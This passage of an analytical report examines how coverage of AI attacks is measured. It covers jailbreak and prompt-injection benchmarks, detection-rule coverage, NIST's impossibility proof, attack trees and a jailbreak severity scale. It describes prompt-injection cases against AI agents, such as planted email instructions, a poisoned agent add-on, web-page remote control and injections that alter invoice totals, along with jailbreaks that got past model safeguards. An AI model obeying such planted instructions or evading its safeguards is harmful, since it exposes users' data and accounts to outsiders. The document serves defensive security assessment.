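The 25% figure applies only to these six benchmarks, which all date from 2023 or 2024. Newer or private tests may fill some of the gaps, so coverage across the whole field could be higher.

The coverage map shows information exfiltration by indirect injection as covered, but the taxonomy has no leaf there, and Iyer and colleagues call the cell a gap in the literature. The broker's forwarded file naturally belongs in this cell, and InjecAgent alone has 544 test cases in which planted instructions try to steal data. The likely cause of the discrepancy is a rule that an attack counts as hijacking if it succeeds only when the model takes an action, such as sending an email. The researchers seem to have applied that rule to the attacks in the papers but sorted the benchmarks' attacks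 by goal. The forwarded file could therefore count as hijacking in the taxonomy and as exfiltration in the coverage map.

### Disputes over labels

People can check a coverage claim only if they agree on which attacks belong in which category. Iyer and colleagues had a second AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, relabel 200 of the attacks that Gemini had classified. Two human experts separately labelled 115.

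| Level of agreement | Number of categories | Two AI models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 4 | 94.5% | 94% |
| Cell (target and technique) | 24 | 80.5% | 86.1% |
| Leaf | 507 | 63.0% | 70.4% |

The AI models differed on the cell for 39 attacks. For 28 of these, they chose the same target and differed only on the technique, most often over whether an attack was persuasion or obfuscation. The people's disagreements were more evenly split, with nine over technique alone and seven involving the target.

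Targets are probably easier to label than techniques, but the gap in the table overstates the difference. Almost three quarters of the leaves belong to safety bypass, so two labellers would often agree on the target even if they were guessing. Agreement on techniques was also harder because Iyer and colleagues define a technique by the defence it bypasses, which nobody can tell from the prompt alone. Damianakis and Psounis got much closer agreement on prompt injection techniques by defining them through tests on the text itself.

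Even people checking the same labels can have different standards. One of the experts accepted 92% of Gemini's labels and the other only 72%, mainly because the second expert wanted the most specific leaf available. A supplier that claims to cover a particular leaf can expect similar disagreements.

The researchers assigned the benchmarks to cells by hand, based on the benchmarks' documentation, so the AI models' disagreements don't directly affect the count of six. But the assignments still required the same kinds of judgement.

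### Twenty-nine names for one attack

Inconsistent names can make a list seem to contain more attacks than it does. The most frequently mentioned attack in the audit is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for strings that make a model comply when added to a request. It appears under 29 names in 376 papers. Another method, AutoDAN, has 11 names. A developer who compiled a list from paper titles could test GCG once and believe that 28 other attacks remained, or mark all 29 as tested and greatly overstate how many attacks the testing covered.

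Broad categories cause the opposite problem. Sixty of the 507 leaves contain at least ten distinct techniques. The largest, for altered images, contains 126, so a developer could test one and claim to have covered the leaf.

New attacks also make any list go out of date. Iyer and colleagues write that roughly 18% of newly reported attacks extend the taxonomy, but their data support only the weaker claim that papers presented the attack as their own invention in that share of all 6,366 mentions. The researchers reviewed the attacks that matched no leaf and found no new type that lacked a category, so new attacks mostly added examples to existing categories.

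That fit is good partly because the taxonomy was built from the same literature, but it still suggests that a claim about broad categories will last longer than a claim about individual attacks. By 10 April, the papers collected for 2026 contained 357 claims of a new attack. A supplier that had tested every attack published by 1 January would have had many more to test by then, even after removing duplicates.

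The list was probably incomplete from the start. In a check of 13 papers, Gemini missed nine lesser-known attacks out of the 85 that a human reader found. The database also contained only eight of the 26 relevant attack papers cited in an independent survey. The techniques in the other 18 were already in the taxonomy because other papers had described them, which supports the completeness of the categories more than that of the attack count.

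### ATT&CK coverage in commercial products

Companies that sell intrusion detection have more experience with coverage claims, and their record is a warning for AI developers. A detection rule is a standing search through a computer's activity records that raises an alert when it finds a certain pattern. The companies label their rules with techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK and advertise how many techniques the rules cover.

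In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (2024), Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined the rules that three commercial products used in October 2022. They counted a technique as covered if at least one rule carried its label.

| Rules counted | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled rules | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| High-risk rules only | No risk scores | 25% | 26% |

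The second row matters because analysts probably give low-risk alerts little attention. A company that bought Splunk for its 52% coverage might respond promptly to alerts for about half of the techniques it covers.

No product had a rule for 53 of ATT&CK's 191 techniques. The researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these to find out why. For 21, there was no effective way to detect the technique, often because innocent activity looks the same. Another 13 targeted systems other than the computers these products monitor, and eight took place on platforms the company doesn't control, as when an intruder reads about it on social media. A vendor could raise its coverage figure by writing rules for such techniques anyway, but its customers would get more false alarms, so 100% coverage of ATT&CK is the wrong aim for this kind of product.

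The labels were also inconsistent. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as a piece of malware or a software flaw, that the rules of at least two products mentioned by name. For 19 of them, no two products shared a technique label. Only one threat had identical labels across products.

Some of this disagreement arises because rules for the same malware can legitimately look for different behaviour. But the labels also differ for two nearly identical rules that search for unusual use of the same Windows program. Elastic labels its rule Command and Control, and Splunk labels its own Exfiltration. These are tactics, so the two companies disagreed about the intruder's intermediate goal as well as the technique. An analyst could conclude from one product that an intruder was taking control of a computer, and from the other that the intruder was stealing data.

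The labels help an analyst understand an alert. The percentages give a rough idea of which behaviour a vendor looks for, but they don't show how likely a product is to catch an intruder, since one rule may detect only one of many ways to carry out a technique. MITRE's guidance warns against treating the matrix as a bingo card, but a risk assessment company told the researchers that some of its customers took 90% coverage to mean 90% secure.

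MITRE also tests security products by imitating known groups of attackers. According to *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024), these tests report whether a product detected each step, not how well it followed the whole attack. Suppose two products each face ten attacks of ten steps. One detects five steps of every attack, and the other detects every step of five attacks and none of the rest. Both cover 50% of the steps, but the second misses half of the attacks entirely.

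### Later work on detection rules

More recent studies have found other ways a coverage figure can mislead, the first of which is the choice of techniques to count. Virkud and colleagues found that Sigma, a large public collection of detection rules, covered 79% of ATT&CK techniques. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) ranked 42 techniques as the most urgent for healthcare and found Sigma rules for only 29% of them. The second figure is much more relevant to a hospital, though the choice of techniques may not explain the whole gap, because the two studies may have matched rules to techniques differently.

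Rules can also weaken while the coverage figure stays the same. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers usually add an exclusion, which tells it to ignore a particular circumstance, such as a backup program reading many files. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) traced nine years of changes to Sigma's rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

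Each exclusion may be sensible, as Dhananjeyan and U acknowledge, but it makes the rule detect a little less. The rule keeps its ATT&CK label, so the claimed coverage stays the same. A quarter of the techniques in the collection had only one rule, and exclusions lasted as long on those rules as on others. Maintainers apparently took no more care when there was no second rule to detect what they had excluded.

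The broker could easily make the same mistake. If a filter for planted instructions kept stopping invoices, the office might exempt mail that appeared to come from its suppliers. The filter would still "cover" indirect prompt injection, but it might now let through the outsider's message, which looks like a supplier's note.

Some researchers have tried to count coverage better. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of data used to test intrusion detectors in the energy sector, gives one point for full coverage, half a point for partial coverage and zero for none. Two AI models do the grading, and the lower grade stands if they disagree. With half points, the benchmarks in the audit by Iyer and colleagues would score five points across 24 cells, or 21%. But *Mind the Gap* also gives a quarter point when the evidence is inconclusive, so a data set that nobody could assess would score 25%.

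*Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)* (2025) uses language models to assign techniques to detection rules, because doing it by hand is slow and error-prone. If every vendor used the same model, their labels might become easier to compare, but consistent labels still wouldn't show that the rules work.

### NIST's proof

The strongest coverage claim is that a system resists every attack. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that, by its account, rules this out. The proof, in Vassilev (2026), *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 discovery that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. Apostol Vassilev, who is also the lead author of NIST's attack taxonomy, told the agency that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

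Vassilev starts with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its owner has a policy that blocks certain prompts, and a "checker" verifies statements about them. The checker works mechanically and accepts a statement only if it is true and has a valid proof. The argument then has four steps:

1. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because someone can always make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless text.
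2. Choose a large number *n*, and consider the statement that every computer program that outputs a particular blocked prompt is longer than *n* bits. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it finds such a case, and outputs that prompt.
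4. The search program consists of some fixed code and the number *n*, which takes little space to write down. A value of one million needs only 20 bits. For a large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

A second theorem extends the result to real systems, which limit prompt length. Here Vassilev assumes that the policy has far fewer rules than there are possible prompts.

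This establishes that some true statements about prompts can't be verified by any checker. But Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy doesn't follow. The statement in the proof concerns the length of computer programs, and a filter doesn't need to know those lengths to recognise a request for a bomb recipe. Also, by definition, the policy already blocks the prompts in the proof.

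A simple counterexample is a system that refuses everything. It has a finite set of rules and no prompt can get past them, though it would be useless. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe". A proof that jailbreaks are unavoidable would need to assume that the system also answers legitimate requests, and Vassilev's theorems include no such condition.

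The practical argument against claims of complete protection is much stronger, and Vassilev makes it too. People can word the same request in an enormous number of ways, and many sentences can have either a harmless or a harmful meaning. Nobody can test every string that fits into a modern model's input. Attackers also adapt, as they did when they found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's first generation of filters. Buyers therefore have good reason to distrust any supplier that claims to stop all jailbreaks, whether or not the argument from Gödel holds.

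Neither argument affects a limited claim, such as that a defense blocks 95% of a stated set of attacks. Vassilev applies the result to systems that contain information they must not reveal, so an owner can still protect a customer file by not giving the system access to it.

Vassilev points out that the proof does not show attackers how to find a successful prompt, and that updating the rules still makes their work harder. NIST recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating defences against them, and planning to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. A supplier that follows this advice can state what it tested, when it did so, and how much effort the testers needed to break the system.

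### One attack per category

MLCommons makes a much narrower claim for version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark. Maple and colleagues claim to cover each of the taxonomy's eight categories with at least one attack, but say they don't cover every variant within them. They use only known classes of attack. The twelve attacks they built can represent at most twelve of the taxonomy's seventeen leaves, or 71%.

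Even this modest claim is slightly stronger than the published results, because Maple and colleagues dropped their only attack for content framing and deception from the analysis.

Coverage also depends on the list it is measured against. In the grid by Iyer and colleagues, the benchmark's prompts would probably fall into three cells, which pair safety bypass with instructional, persuasion and obfuscation techniques. Complete coverage of MLCommons's categories would then be 12.5% coverage of the grid, and HarmBench already covers those three cells.

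MLCommons's claim is still better than most because it specifies the list, the counting rule and what the benchmark leaves out, but an outsider can't fully check it. MLCommons keeps the exact attacks secret so that developers can't tune their models to them and attackers can't copy them, and it keeps the evidence for review by authorised auditors and trusted researchers. A buyer has to rely on those reviewers to confirm that each attack belongs in its category and is a fair example of it.

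## How each scheme maps onto a threat model

A buyer who knows which attacks a supplier tested still has to decide whether those are the ones to worry about. That depends on the buyer's threat model, and neither scheme specifies every part of that model.

| Part of the threat model | The broker's answer | What a goal category adds | What a technique category adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider with no account | Little, since many people want the same thing | Little, since anyone can copy a technique |
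| Access | Can send mail to the office | Nothing | The least access the attacker needs |
| Resources | A few hundred dollars | Nothing | A rough idea of cost and skill |
| Asset | Customers' files | The kind of asset, such as private information | Usually nothing |
| Goal | Fraud | The harm, property or step, depending on the scheme | Usually nothing |

NIST's taxonomy fills in more than a plain list of goals would, because it also records the attacker's capabilities.

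Papers about techniques often have the same gaps in their threat models. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) separates attackers who see only a model's replies from those who can inspect its internals, and excludes those who can retrain it. The attacker's goal is to get harmful content with little effort, from as many prompts and models as possible. This threat model is enough for comparing jailbreaks, but it wouldn't help the broker work out which assets are at risk.

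### Access in research and in practice

Of the parts of a threat model, the attacker's access most quickly shortens the list of attacks. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could reach in their systems, then compared the answers with what published attacks require. These attacks include *backdoor* attacks, in which someone tampers with training so that a chosen pattern later triggers a wrong answer, and *evasion* attacks, in which someone alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong answer.

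| Attack | Security property | What the attacker must reach | Respondents who allow outsiders this access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Integrity | Training data and the model's inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, with knowledge of the model | Integrity | The model's inputs and internals | 4.1% |
| Evasion, without it | Integrity | The model's inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Confidentiality | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |

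Backdoors and the simpler kind of evasion both breach integrity, but outsiders had the access needed for evasion about seven times as often as the access needed for backdoors. A defender who knew only the attacker's goal would miss this difference.

Grosse and colleagues found that all six kinds of attack they examined were possible in at least some settings, but researchers tended to assume that attackers have more access than they really do. Of 16 papers on poisoning (tampering with training data to make a model perform badly), 13 assumed the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the data. Fewer than 11% of survey respondents got that much of their data from public sources.

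Some of the mismatch is less serious than it looks. In eight of the 11 papers compared on evasion without knowledge of the model, the attacks needed 100 to 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of respondents set a query limit in that range. But an attack that needs 100 queries also works on a system that allows a million, and about 29% of respondents allowed at least 100. The backdoor figure is probably too low as well, since 48% of respondents adapted models made by someone else, which an attacker could have tampered with earlier.

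The survey ran from April to July 2023 and left out people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to email assistants. Newer work hasn't replaced it. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still describes researchers studying models alone while companies run them inside larger systems. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that professionals with a security background worried more about attacks on AI, but it surveyed only 12 people.

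### The system and the user's task

Even a precise technique label can leave out facts about the system that determine whether an attack is possible, or whether something counts as an attack. Suppose a document says to send the finished report to a certain address. An assistant that sends the report has been hijacked if the user asked for a summary, but is working correctly if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions.

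Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, classify an indirect prompt injection together with the user's task and the system. They use nine yes-or-no distinctions, including each only if it changes what a defence has to do. Some concern the system, such as whether it trusts the source of the text. Others concern the user's task, such as whether the injection shares its topic. The rest describe the injected instruction, such as whether it takes effect only under a stated condition.

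Nine such distinctions allow 512 combinations. If the broker's assistant keeps no memory or other lasting settings, the broker can rule out attacks that try to change them, which removes half the combinations. The labels also depend on the broker's policies. If the office trusts mail from suppliers, an attacker who takes over a supplier's account can send the same instructions from a trusted source, and a defence that restricts only untrusted text no longer applies.

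Chang and colleagues also showed how a test can miss the attacks in a buyer's threat model. They took 40 attacks on an office assistant from an existing benchmark, none of which worked against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They had another model rewrite each one so that the injection was conditional, concerned the user's own topic and changed only the content of an action or answer, for example by making the assistant report the wrong total on an invoice.

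Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded with no added defence. Only one succeeded against CaMeL, which separates planning from the reading of untrusted text, but the assistant completed just 27.5% of its users' tasks. With PromptArmor, which tries to remove injected instructions, three attacks succeeded and the assistant completed 90% of tasks. These counts are too small to rank the defences, and the researchers changed three properties of the attacks at once, so they can't tell which mattered. Still, the results from the original 40 attacks would have falsely reassured a broker whose assistant reads invoices.

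### STRIDE

*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) presented STRIDE, a checklist that starts from what could go wrong, to Microsoft's product teams. Microsoft later paired each kind of threat with the security property it violates.

| Threat | Property | Example in the broker's office |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger poses as a supplier |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters a customer's file |
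| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Someone denies having sent a file, and no log proves otherwise |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A customer's file reaches a stranger |
| Denial of service | Availability | The assistant stops working |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A stranger gets the use of an employee's permissions |

Kohnfelder and Garg distinguish a *threat*, a possible bad event, from the *vulnerability* that makes it possible and the *attack* that exploits the vulnerability. These correspond roughly to a goal, a mechanism and an instance of a technique. STRIDE lists only threats, of which it has six. Developers go through a product's design and consider how each threat could happen. Microsoft had earlier asked its staff to brainstorm threats from a diagram, and found that they did better with some structure.

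According to Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE*, each category has its own mitigations, so developers who classify a threat should know how to deal with it. This approach works better for ordinary software than for the forwarded file. The obvious remedy for information disclosure is to restrict who can read the file, but the assistant needs to read it. The attack also involves spoofing, and arguably elevation of privilege.

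The same Microsoft post says that the categories overlap considerably and that STRIDE isn't a rigorous classification. Overlap does little harm in a checklist, because developers can still find a threat that appears under more than one category.

STRIDE doesn't specify who the attacker is or what resources they have. It also has no obvious category for a legitimate user who gets weapons advice from a chatbot, though Iyer and colleagues adapted STRIDE for their audit of AI benchmarks.

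### Attack trees

Attack trees take the attacker's resources into account. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) puts the attacker's goal at the root of a tree, divides it into ways of achieving it, and then divides those again. Some branches are alternatives, so the attacker needs only one, and others are required steps, so the attacker must complete them all.

A defender estimates the cost of each step at the ends of the branches, then works up to the root. At each branching point, the defender takes the lowest cost if the steps are alternatives, or adds the costs if all the steps are required. The result at the root is the cost of the cheapest attack.

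Here is a small tree for the broker, with invented costs. The goal is to get a copy of a customer's file, and the three main branches are alternatives.

- Plant instructions in an email: $410, the sum of three steps
  - Get the message into the office mailbox: $10
  - Find wording that the assistant obeys: $400
  - Have the assistant send the file: $0
- Log in as an employee: $750, the sum of two steps
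  - Get a password: $150, the cheaper of buying a stolen one ($150) and tricking an employee ($300)
  - Get past the second login check: $600
- Bribe an employee: $5,000

The cheapest attack is the planted email, at $410. If the broker required an employee to approve any file sent to a new address, and fooling the employee cost the outsider $900, the email attack would cost $1,310. Logging in would then be the cheapest attack, at $750, and spending more on the assistant would achieve nothing until the broker also made logging in harder.

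An attack cost of $750 will deter someone who expects to make $600 from the file, but not someone who expects to make $1,000. Schneier stresses that an attack tree is useful only if you also know about the likely attackers, including their skill, money and willingness to take risks. Bored graduate students probably won't resort to bribery, but organised criminals might.

Schneier's example was PGP, a program for encrypting email. People argued about the length of its encryption keys, but his attack tree showed that recording someone's keystrokes was far easier than breaking even the shorter key. AI developers could make a similar mistake by perfecting a filter for one kind of jailbreak while an easier one still works.

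An attack tree can include both goals and techniques, but an attack's style matters only if it changes a cost. If role-play and a routine business note would each take $400 worth of attempts, the broker can treat them as one branch. Measurements such as the $58 that Timm and colleagues estimated for breaking Grok 4.5 could in principle replace some of the guessed costs.

The main weakness of an attack tree is that it needs a complete list of branches. Leaving out an alternative can make the cheapest attack look more expensive than it is, but never cheaper, so an incomplete tree tends to make a system look safer than it is. Schneier recommended passing the tree to other people and adding to it, perhaps for months. A good catalogue of techniques would speed that up. Costs also change, and they may fall quickly when attackers can use an AI model to write and test the wording of an attack.

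### From incidents up to an attack graph

MITRE has worked in the opposite direction, from observed techniques towards a picture of how attacks unfold. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can act across a user's accounts and computer without constant supervision. In its *OpenClaw Investigation*, published on 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) examined four incidents from the previous two weeks:

- *Exposed controls (25 January).* A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. They gave access to stored login details and to the agent itself.
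- *A poisoned add-on (26 January).* Researchers hid a malicious prompt in an add-on for the agent. They also exploited weaknesses in the site that distributed it to make it seem trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads in an hour.
- *A malicious link (1 February).* A researcher showed that one click could let an attacker change the agent's settings, turn off its requests for confirmation and take over the computer.
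- *Remote control (3 February).* Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used instructions in a web page to make the agent take continuing orders from a distant server.

MITRE labelled the attack steps with techniques from ATLAS and joined them into a graph of attack paths. Prompt injection, use of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration kept recurring. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on.

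Blocking a common technique may not stop attackers, because they may have a substitute. It cuts off every path to their goal only if the technique is a chokepoint. In MITRE's summaries, prompts help carry out three of the four attacks, but the malicious link worked by changing settings. A perfect defence against prompt injection would apparently not have stopped that attack.

The investigation was more useful for showing where defences were missing. MITRE matched most techniques with mitigations, such as limiting the agent's permissions or requiring human approval. It listed the mitigation as still under investigation for one of the three recurring techniques, changing the agent's configuration.

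The graph gives a defender a list of techniques and much of the access part of a threat model, but little about the attacker. MITRE suggests using the maturity of techniques as a rough guide to how likely they are in practice. However, security researchers carried out all four attacks, so the pattern may reflect researchers' interests more than criminals' likely choices. The incidents show what an attacker could take over, but not what they would want from it.

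A team that starts from ATLAS has to add the other parts of a threat model. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft maintained by the project's community, combines ATLAS with data-flow diagrams and a list of the components the model covers.

### Techniques as clues to the attacker

Techniques might still help identify dangerous attackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse. They matched the accounts' activity to ATT&CK techniques and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model could help and the actual or possible damage.

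The number of techniques was a weak predictor of risk. Its correlation with the risk score was 0.27, so it accounted for about 7% of the variation. One group that ran a largely automated espionage campaign scored 100 while using 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because its software let the AI link the stages of an attack with little human help, and ATT&CK had no category for that.

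The scores suggest that a defender learns more about an attacker from a few revealing techniques than from a long list. The 54 accounts that used AI to move between computers inside a victim's network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. However, Anthropic devised the score and chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the figures may not describe attackers in general.

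### The dispute over Fable 5

The parts of a threat model became a matter of government policy in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and, for selected partners, Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

On 12 June, after learning of the report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

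Both sides accepted that someone had got past a safeguard, but they disagreed about how much it mattered. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, officials stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and the order followed when Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow, and later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

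The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also announced that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In a follow-up post, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It uses four scores to assign a jailbreak one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

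| Score | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works for more targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and less skill with AI models |
| Discoverability | Attackers can find or obtain the technique more easily |

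If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. Assessors can raise that level, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a serious flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic's worked example uses Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find it that month, so a jailbreak that let a model find it would have been serious. The same finding today would give the attacker no new capability, because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

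None of the four scores depends on the attack's style. A cipher and a role-play prompt get the same level if they unlock equally useful help, work on the same number of tasks, and are equally easy to find and use. Technique still matters because it affects how much effort an attack takes and how widely it works, much as it does in an attack tree.

The scale doesn't cover who is asking, which a developer usually can't see. Anthropic intends Fable 5 to refuse high-risk requests, such as those for help with developing exploits, from everyone until the company can better identify legitimate security testers. When a threat model doesn't specify the attacker, restrictions meant for attackers also affect legitimate users.

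### Objections to the scale

Capability gain depends on which tools count as already available. The test closely follows Anthropic's defence in June, when it argued that weaker models could do the same things. If officials had accepted that comparison, the Amazon jailbreak would have scored CJS-0 however easy it was to use. The comparison makes sense for a single jailbreak, but it could hide a gradual decline in safety, because each newly released model that helps attackers makes the next model's failures look less serious.

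Adding the scores is also questionable, because very different jailbreaks can get the same total. A hypothetical jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability totals 6, and so does one that scores 1, 2, 2 and 1. But the first could give experts a dangerous new ability, while the second offers a modest one to more people. Assessors can raise the first jailbreak's score, but only by using their judgement, and a common scale was supposed to reduce the need for that.

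CNAS proposes a different set of four factors: how many requests a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked material is, how many people can obtain or reproduce the method, and "depth". Depth is whether the jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also through a long conversation or an agent's extended work. Anthropic doesn't score depth separately, although it matters a good deal for cyberattacks with many steps. CNAS would also have US government agencies make the assessment.

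Even "universal jailbreak", the most alarming label, has no settled definition. Timm and colleagues, for example, set a lower threshold for it than Anthropic's first bounty did. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the companies are looking for a standard definition.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* questions whether AI companies should own the scale used to rate their own products. It favors an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The writer has a conflict of interest as a founding member of that project, but so do the AI companies.

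Resilient Cyber's more important objection is that a jailbreak score has the same limitation as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Companies often used CVSS ratings to decide what to repair first, even though the basic score doesn't reflect whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer matters. Similarly, the same jailbreak technique may do little damage to a customer service chatbot and a great deal to an agent that controls a company's servers.

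That criticism is fair when someone uses the score alone, but a developer rating a jailbreak can't know every customer's system. The broker would have to add what the assistant can open, where it can send things and who would gain from misusing it. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations to skip that work, as they did with CVSS.
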